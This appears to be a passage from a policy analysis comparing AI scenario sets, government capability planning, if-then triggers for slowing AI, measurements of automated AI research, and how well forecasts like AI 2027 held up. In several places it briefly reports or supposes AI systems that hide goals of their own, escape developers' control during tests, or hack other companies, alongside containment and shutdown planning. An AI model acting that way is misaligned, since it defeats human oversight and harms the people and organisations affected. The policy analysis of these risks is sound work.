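The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five important uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

The new set, published in June 2026, uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely access to it spreads, how secure it is, how much people use it, whether it replaces workers, and whether countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. There are again five narratives:

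| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows | People use AI cautiously, and few lose their jobs |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows | Many countries and companies have strong models, and criminals use them too |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Progress continues | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
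| Take-Off | AI beats experts at almost all mental work | The United States and China race, and AI systems hide goals of their own |

The advisers do not estimate how likely each scenario is. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and work out what changes.

Six scores with five possible values each allow 15,625 combinations, so a policy that works in all five narratives could still fail in many futures they don't cover. In one such future, AI is very capable but few people use it. The advisers acknowledge that this could happen, for example if access is tightly restricted, but their narratives generally assume that better AI gets used more. The lowest level of the capability scale may also be out of date already. It describes AI in 2030 that supports scientific discoveries without driving breakthroughs on its own,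 but in mathematics AI was producing major new results by late 2026.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a different set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers listed 25 factors that might shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI. The researchers discarded the implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant ones among the 512 possible combinations of answers. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, which they revised with comments from 20 experts. CFG's *The future of AI* presents these as five trajectories with two endings each. CFG didn't assign likelihoods either.

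A rule that excludes one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. CFG used such a rule to exclude an arms race between the United States and China before AI has automated AI research, reasoning that AI wouldn't become a national security priority until then. That rule is doubtful, because the two governments could easily start racing when they expect AI to automate research.

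At the same stage, CFG left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, though it says these futures aren't unlikely. One of the finished endings does describe a fairly happy world of open models, but a set with too few such futures would make restrictions on open models look more robust than they are.

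### Verification in five futures

In *AI Preparedness*, the think tank CFG used its trajectories to choose policies for Europe. It started with more than 40 options and asked evaluators to judge how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one was, and how well it would work in each trajectory. The evaluators also voted for their top ten. CFG kept 20, including common rules for European capital markets, better pay for AI experts in government, and AI-powered cyber defence.

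Another of the twenty is verification technology. CFG thinks Europe could supply it as a neutral broker, because neither the United States nor China would trust a system the other controlled.

| Trajectory | What happens | CFG's view of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI progress slows | Less urgent, though useful to have ready |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Moderately useful for enforcing competition rules |
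| Arms Race | The United States and China compete over AI | Essential |
| Diplomacy | An AI incident or strong evidence of danger leads to negotiations | Essential |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own improvement | Important, because hardware records still work when people can't judge what AI is doing |

This partly supports the invented payoffs above, since verification is worth least in a plateau. But CFG rates verification highest in the two trajectories where rival governments most need to trust each other, while the columns of the payoff table differ only in how fast AI improves. If a fast takeoff leaves no time to negotiate, the payoff from verification in that column could fall from 9 to −1. Retraining would then be at least as good in every future, and no rule would pick verification. The case for verification therefore depends on a deal still being possible in a fast takeoff, and CFG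 notes that success requires both Washington and Beijing to take part.

CFG's ratings are a fairly lenient test. They run from "essential" down to "less relevant", so they can show that a policy would be of little use in a scenario, but rarely that it would do harm. CFG also flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a significant downside in some scenario, so a serious problem that only one evaluator spotted would not have triggered the flag.

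CFG also warns governments against picking only some of the twenty, because they depend on one another. A European laboratory for AI research, for instance, would need the new computing centres. The whole package is therefore less robust than its parts, because it can fail if governments reject even a few of them. CFG rates the political feasibility of one part, the capital markets reform, as low.

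### What a government would have to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start from crises, rather than from a list of policies as CFG did, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each one. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. The team lists 65 capabilities, each defined as a function applied to a target, such as containing (the function) AI systems that are already in use (the target).

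The team first needed a varied set of crises. An American planning exercise in the 2000s shows what can go wrong. Twelve of its 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities that came out of it leaned heavily towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues therefore chose their dimensions in advance. They took four classes of threat and gave each class three yes-or-no axes:

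| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in a few hands or many? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the use of AI authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the use of AI authorised? | Is the AI in a few hands or many? |
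| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the AI in a few hands or many? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring more severe scenarios when several fit. Four full classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures).

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria. The first three are yes-or-no gates, and the other two are scored from 1 to 3.

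| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it do? |

If a capability isn't deployable in this sense, somebody must start building it before the crisis. The other ratings also depend on when the government acts, so raters go through the scenario step by step until they reach a point where the scenario has created a need, a well-meaning government would know about the need and agree to act, and the capability could still reach its target. Choosing the point this way accounts for warnings that arrive late.

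The team gives each scenario a severity, S, of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. Two formulas then count the scenarios in which a capability is worth having:

No-regret count = number of scenarios with A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Insurance count = number of scenarios with N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

The first formula, the no-regret count, is the number of scenarios in which the capability helps at least somewhat and doesn't do severe harm. The second is the number of catastrophes in which the capability helps and no alternative would be enough. Despite its name, the no-regret count has little to do with minimax regret, because it doesn't compare a capability with the alternatives. Neither formula includes the cost of building the capability.

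The counts can rank capabilities in opposite orders. In an invented set of ten scenarios, four are catastrophes. A standing arrangement for working with allies helps somewhat in all ten and does no harm, but is indispensable in only one of the catastrophes. A means of cutting off a rogue AI is useful only in the four catastrophes, where nothing can replace it. In two of them it also does severe harm, because hospitals rely on the same data centres. The arrangement with allies therefore scores 10 for no regret and 1 for insurance, while the cut-off scores 2 for no regret and 4 for insurance.

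### What the pilot found

The team has tried the method on 13 of its 65 capabilities. Covering all 65 across the 28 scenarios would mean rating 1,820 pairs. The team's own members did the rating, and each capability had at most two ratings. The team describes the results as illustrative.

Twelve of the 13 capabilities mostly required preparation before the crisis. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 percent) and concentration of power (57 percent). It was narrower for biology (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where governments already have institutions that could help.

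In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of having them all ready. A government that prepares them one at a time might therefore gain little protection until it has nearly finished. In a scenario about winning the race to AGI, none of the capabilities was indispensable. The team suggests that its list may have a gap, or that this isn't a problem for emergency response. The second explanation is plausible, because once somebody has won the race, it may be too late for anything except what governments agreed earlier.

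Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried. They suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start on both before it has decided how much risk to accept. They recommend two cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

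Those steps seem sensible, but the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, and they overlap in other ways. For example, any scenario that counts under the strictest rule about side effects also counts as no-regret. The remaining rule counts only scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis, and it ranks the capabilities very differently. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use qualifies in 32 percent, more than any other capability.

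Mengesha and colleagues choose not to weight the scenarios by probability, but they acknowledge that the results then depend on how many scenarios of each kind the library contains. Only seven scenarios threaten humanity's existence, so a capability that helps only in those can qualify in at most about a quarter of the total. The insurance results also exclude the cyberattack scenarios, because the team hasn't rated their severity.

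As a check, the team compared its library of scenarios with the British government's five narratives. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the narratives, but few could happen in the Slow Burn narrative. The capabilities are therefore robust across different AI crises but less so across different speeds of AI progress. The method also doesn't determine when a government should act, so governments need triggers for that.

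### Resilience, and what it may miss

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop planning around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. The biggest dangers would then come from people and companies using AI for their own ends, for example to entrench inequality or undermine democracy.

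They don't want policymakers to base their decisions on probabilities, because there are no comparable cases or exact models of AI catastrophe, and estimates vary by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and it may not even be clear whether a policy would help or harm. They don't think compromise will work either, because defences against one danger can make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everybody.

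Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add a condition the other methods lack: a policy should also be acceptable to people with different values, and the state shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, it is much easier to justify paying for defences against AI than requiring a licence to build it.

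"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a strategy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. It sorts resilience measures into four groups and calls three of them "no regret", meaning they are worth taking however AI develops. The first of these three protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by bringing more technical experts into government and funding research on AI risks. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and help for defenders who want to use AI.

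Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the fourth group of measures, which includes releasing open models and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these measures, but cautiously and ready to change course. Changing course would be harder with open models than with regulators, because a government can merge its regulators again but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Pursuing these measures also fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test of robustness, because the measures could do great harm if the pair's main assumption is wrong. It makes sense only if they think superintelligence is fairly unlikely, which is a rough probability estimate even without a number.

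Someone who takes superintelligence seriously can also object that the "no regret" measures leave out what matters most in the worst cases. A government can learn from an early warning that an AI system has escaped, but the warning doesn't stop the system. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this objection some support. Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes that didn't threaten humanity's existence. The other four were needed only in the existential scenarios, and all were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. A government that chose capabilities by how often they help would probably leave these until last. With so few ratings, the result is tentative, but it is a reason to look harder at containment.

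The two positions may be compatible, because a government can prepare to shut down a particular data centre in an emergency without limiting who may build AI the rest of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably worry that someone could abuse this power, and the pilot's existential scenarios about concentration of power suggest why. Those scenarios needed the same four forms of containment, but the person able to order a shutdown could be the one seizing control. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest for chips, would reduce that danger.

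Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they find it hard to locate a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Since AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control during tests, the two have continued to develop their view, most recently in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). People can reject this view and still like the policies that it recommends. *AI is not normal technology* calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, partly because America and its allies must not slow down their defences while their adversaries get better at attacking. This is some evidence that the policies are robust, although people who support a policy for opposite reasons may disagree about how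 to carry it out.

### Twenty-three recommendations

The Institute for Progress (IFP) applied a narrower test when it assessed the July letter from AI company employees. It wanted measures that would be worth having whether or not AI soon automates AI research. Each measure also had to focus on serious and irreversible harms, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator likely to be misused.

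IFP arrived at 23 recommendations in seven areas. They cover openness about automated research, the government's ability to understand it, guidelines for managing its risks, verification, resilience, a longer American lead over China, and cooperation with other countries. Six concern verification, more than any other area except the American lead.

One of the six is for government and industry to form a consortium to develop the technology. Its work would include a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and the teams sign mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would show early which devices a determined cheat can defeat. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies would work on finding foreign data centres without the owners' help, in case a deal comes before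 the devices are ready.

IFP also points to uses for verification that don't need a treaty, such as letting AI companies prove to one another that they aren't training models on dangerous virus research. In the earlier example, if such uses raised verification's payoff in a plateau from −1 to 1, its expected value would rise from 2.0 to 2.8, equal to that of retraining, even with only a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff.

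The three sets of recommendations overlap, though they come from groups with quite different views.

| Measure | CFG | IFP | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI to help defend against cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Not among the twenty | Yes | Yes |
| Verification technology | Yes | Yes | Only international cooperation in general |
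| Tighter American controls on AI chips | Not among the twenty | Yes | No |
| Open models | Research to make them safer | Not among the 23 | Yes, cautiously |

The agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the groups are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were among the 20 experts who commented on CFG's scenarios, so CFG's support for verification isn't fully independent of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor start from premises that most of the others reject, so their agreement with the others on expertise and cyber defence is stronger evidence.

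Tighter chip export controls could pass IFP's test by holding up whether or not AI automates research, and still fail if IFP is wrong about the effects of restricting access. IFP wants to tighten the controls to give America more time to manage the risks of automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor count export controls among the policies that concentrate AI in a few hands, and they think such policies make society more fragile.

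The measures also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, and $80 million a year for an early warning system for new diseases. If AI progress stalled, the government would have somewhat more expertise than it needed, and the warning system would still detect natural outbreaks. If tighter chip controls led China to build up its own chip industry faster, as Scher and Thiergart thought they might, America couldn't undo that by lifting the controls.

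## Building the ability to act and agreeing when to use it

A government can decide whether to build verification devices and then, perhaps years later, decide whether to use them. If it regrets paying for the devices, it can leave them unused, whereas it may be unable to undo the effects of chip controls. Scenarios tend to merge the two decisions, probably because a story in which engineers spend three years on a device that nobody ever needs would be dull, even though that outcome may be quite likely.

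### What an option is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing the means to slow AI down costs $1 billion and that using them costs another $30 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that AI has a 10 percent chance of proving dangerous, and that dangerous AI does $200 billion of damage unless somebody slows it down.

A country that does nothing can expect to lose 0.1 × $200 billion = $20 billion. One that slows AI at once loses $31 billion. One that develops the means now and uses them only if the danger appears can expect to lose $1 billion + 0.1 × $30 billion = $4 billion.

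Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. In this example, it makes preparing $16 billion better than doing nothing, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the country never uses what it built. Preparing is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above about 0.6 percent, while an immediate slowdown is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above 15.5 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 12 percent can therefore both support preparing and oppose a slowdown today.

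The example assumes that the danger becomes visible in time and that the country then acts. Either assumption can fail.

### What the July letter asked for

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools with which people could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the 1,324 signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later coordination and did not call for a change of pace now.

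The letter did not say when to use the tools, and its supporters soon gave different answers. By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies slowing down yet, but it supports preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand a crude measure such as a ban on data centres. They could all agree to build the tools, but they would still need to agree on what should trigger their use.

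### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if something crosses a particular threshold. It has to name the threshold, the measure and whoever must act. For example, a government might announce that if AI does more than half of a company's research, the Commerce Department will make the company move a third of its computing power from AI research to safety work and serving customers. (The numbers are invented, but IFP proposes shifting resources in roughly this way.)

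Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a commitment can specify who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. A town can agree to evacuate if its river reaches five metres without knowing which year the flood will come, but before the water rises, its officials must have buses and the legal power to order people out. Mengesha and colleagues likewise want governments to arrange their own authority, resources and expertise well before AI crosses a threshold.

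The town still needs one forecast, of how fast the river can rise. If it can rise from five metres to the doorsteps in two hours and evacuation takes six, five metres is too high a threshold. A trigger for slowing AI is likewise useful only if it fires early enough for the slowdown to be in place when it is needed.

Suppose a country needs a pause by the time AI can do half-year software projects, about 1,000 hours of skilled work, and its monitoring devices take 24 months to build. IFP estimates that AI's time horizon doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, the horizon takes about 25 months to grow from 80 hours (two working weeks) to 1,000, so a trigger to start building at 80 hours leaves just enough time. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time halves, the same trigger leaves less than 13 months. To have 24 months, the country would need to set the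 trigger at under nine hours.

If the country has already built the devices and needs only three months to install them, a trigger at about 550 hours is early enough, even at the faster pace. Preparing early therefore lets the country set a later trigger, when people have better evidence about whether the danger is real.

### RAND's two triggers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives two examples of triggers: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either event should make decision-makers revise plans that assume advanced AI is far away. Sarma and colleagues do not want the response to be automatic, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They note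 that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these.

METR's time horizon is the closest measure of the first trigger, but it requires a model to succeed only half the time. A manager is unlikely to say that AI can do a project unaided if it fails that often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is probably that testers need to know how long a skilled person would take, which is slow and expensive to find out for a project of several weeks.

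For the second trigger, the closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude, its AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise.

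On the same scale, AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90 percent of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. So if "substantially automated" means that AI collaborates, Anthropic passed RAND's threshold some time ago. If it means that AI leads, the company was about halfway to it in August, and if it means full autonomy, none of the work qualified.

Two other measurements came out in the autumn. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

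| Measurement | Result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | Claude leads 26% of the work | Tasks at one company, as rated by Claude | How much faster the research goes, and other companies |
| METR's assessment | Capabilities advance about twice as fast as before | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Which tasks AI does |
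| Hong and colleagues' test | The best models score 65% | Quality of work such as graphic design and planning research | Work inside an AI company, and its speed |

None of these measures exactly what RAND's trigger describes, and the trigger may also fire too late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of the year. If that is right, a trigger at 50 percent gives about six months' warning, which might be enough to install existing devices but not to develop new ones.

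### When people dispute the threshold

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses its own threshold for dramatic acceleration when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Less than three months later, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's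 early warning threshold.

METR's estimate can't settle the argument. Mowshowitz gives its interval as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the true figure could easily be above or below two.

Estimates also differ on how much AI must speed up researchers' work before the overall pace of progress doubles. In April, Anthropic thought the speed-up would have to be about fortyfold, ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put it at around fivefold. In Cotra's simple model, computing power also drives progress, so doubling the overall pace requires researchers to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. If their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine. New ideas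 also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as fast. That is well above Redwood's figure and slightly above Cotra's, but less than a third of Anthropic's figure from April, so a threshold based on staff speed-up would not have ended the dispute.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The new threshold may well be better, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that any company whose model crosses a threshold while seeming harmless will change the threshold or find a way to ignore that it was crossed.

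The obvious remedy is to agree on the number, the test and who will run it before anyone is close to the threshold. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draft thresholds with public input, and thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. For example, someone who is sure that AI will never make research ten times faster gives up little by agreeing on what to do if it does.

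### When companies hold the measurements

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean readers must largely take METR's word for its conclusions.

People who study only released models could miss the acceleration. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, and Mowshowitz says the speed-up is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in January that evidence on automated research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

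Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like the 26 percent, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Amodei says this work has begun, and he wants legislation to require such evaluators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measurements, since none wants to be the only one publishing them.

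A law may have to go further. According to IFP, neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP also proposes placing government staff inside the companies. If those staff could see what Anthropic redacted, the government could judge, without revealing a company's secrets to competitors, whether it had crossed a threshold.

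### False alarms

A trigger can also fire when there is no danger. A model might do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, or research might speed up for a while and then stall. Sarma and colleagues write that rules introduced too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open models and weaken defences that rely on AI. A false alarm would probably also make officials slower to believe the next warning.

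To see how much this matters, suppose the country in the first example has two independent warning signals. Each appears in 70 percent of the futures in which AI is dangerous and in 10 percent of those in which it is safe. The table gives the country's total expected loss under four rules, in billions of dollars.

| When the country slows AI | If a slowdown costs $30 billion | If a slowdown costs $100 billion |
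|---|---|---|
| Never, and it does not prepare | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| When one particular signal appears | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| When either signal appears | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Only when both appear | 12.9 | 17.0 |

If a slowdown would do fairly little harm, the country should act on either signal and accept the false alarms. If it would do a lot of harm, the country should wait for both signals, even though it will then miss about half of the real dangers. This supports responding in stages. One signal could bring in inspectors or stop a company from using its newest model for research, and a second could start a general slowdown. Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining several imperfect indicators. Combining them helps less if they share a flaw, as two benchmarks might if the answers to both have leaked onto the internet.

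### Misuse of the tools

A government that can slow down every AI company can also slow down a single company because its chatbot criticises the president. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody abuses this power and does $200 billion of damage. That adds $10 billion to the expected cost of every rule that involves preparing. Even the best of these rules in the cheaper case then has an expected cost of $20.7 billion, slightly more than never building the ability at all.

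A well-chosen trigger gives some protection against abuse. If a government may act only after an outside evaluator reports that a company has crossed a published threshold, it has less room to punish its critics. But whoever controls the evaluator can control the trigger, so the evaluator has to be independent of both the government and the companies.

IFP's criteria already rule out creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. Mengesha and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a government builds only capabilities whose use takes its own money and effort and endangers nobody else. Better monitoring would probably meet this rule, but the power to shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on probably would not, even though a shutdown might be the only way to stop an escaped AI system. A government that wants that power anyway could keep essential services on separate machines,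 so that a shutdown would do less harm whether the threat was real or a false alarm.

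## How scenario work has been checked

If a scenario leads a government to build the power to shut down data centres, the government should know how far it can trust such scenarios. Suppose a scenario published today describes an AI-run cyberattack in 2028 that frightens the United States and China into a pause, and recommends developing sensors to verify the pause. In 2030 a reviewer could ask whether the attack and the pause happened, whether the writers understood what causes such events, and whether the sensors helped.

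Whether a scenario's prediction comes true and whether its recommendation proves useful are separate questions. For example, a scenario might predict that two governments will agree to a pause after a cyberattack, and recommend developing sensors to verify it. The governments might instead agree to a pause because of unemployment, and rely on inspectors because the sensors are too easy to fool. The scenario would have predicted the pause correctly, but the work on sensors would have been wasted. Or there might be no pause, but the sensors would still be useful if AI companies used them to check one another's safety promises.

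Nearly all the published checks have tested only whether the events in a scenario happened. That is fair for *AI 2027*, because the AI Futures Project said it was aiming for predictive accuracy, but it would be a poor test of *AI 2040*, whose authors think it unlikely that anyone will follow their advice.

### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" has had the longest time to be tested against events. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025), Jonny Spicer identified and graded each of its predictions for the first three years it covers.

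| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

These rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, out of 35. Spicer's total row also lists 35 predictions, but counts only 8 as partly right and 6 as wrong. The share of wrong predictions rose from about one in ten to almost one in three by the third year, which is unsurprising because each year of the story builds on the one before.

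Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer thought the prediction that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 was among the least accurate, but a reader thought it was exactly right. Spicer also had an AI model grade the predictions, and its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model also graded a prediction about 2030, which could not yet be checked.

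Kokotajlo's score of 19 out of 35, or 54 percent, is also hard to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the year ahead, counts 33 out of 69 as correct, or 48 percent. Kokotajlo scored higher while looking up to three years ahead, but the two sets of predictions may not have been equally difficult.

Kokotajlo discussed the later years of his forecast with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly predicted that developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work for longer, in groups that check one another's output. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. But he thought AI agents would learn by playing games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies mostly trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner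 than they did.

Kokotajlo's errors would have mattered to anyone who used his story to prepare. A reader in 2021 might well have spent the next few years on defences against AI propaganda, a danger Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about. He can't be sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He was right that export controls on chips would come, but they arrived almost two years before he expected, so a company that had planned to be ready by his date would have been too late.

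### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. From the quantitative ones, they estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. But seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep those from dominating. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts it at 70 to 90 percent as of August.

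An outsider's assessment of "AI 2027" was similar to that of its authors, who may be tempted to grade themselves kindly. The consultant Johannes Haus divided the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and, until this autumn, put progress at about 70 percent of the predicted pace, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026).

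Some individual results were far from the average. The revenue figures for 2026 in this table come from Benjamin Todd's 2026 review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
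| The leading company earns $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

The pace affects when the intelligence explosion should begin. In the story it begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which takes us to December 2027. At 90 percent they become 23, and the date is March 2027. A verification device that took two years to build, started on the day *AI 2027* came out, would have been ready in good time at the slower pace and about a month late at the faster one. (The authors expected growth in computing power to slow down, which would push the dates back somewhat.)

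Judging the scenario by a single figure for pace also means assuming that the world is following the story and differs only in speed, which can mislead. In the hopeful ending, for example, OpenBrain uses its lead to switch to safer AI. If the best companies are really within two months of one another, none of them can do this alone for long, even if everything else happens on schedule.

According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review checked the scenario and found it largely right about revenue, data centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. Spicer had a similar impression of the 2021 story. This is a problem for people who use scenarios to prepare, because many of the recommended measures, such as verification devices, depend on politics.

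### The dispute over the timelines model

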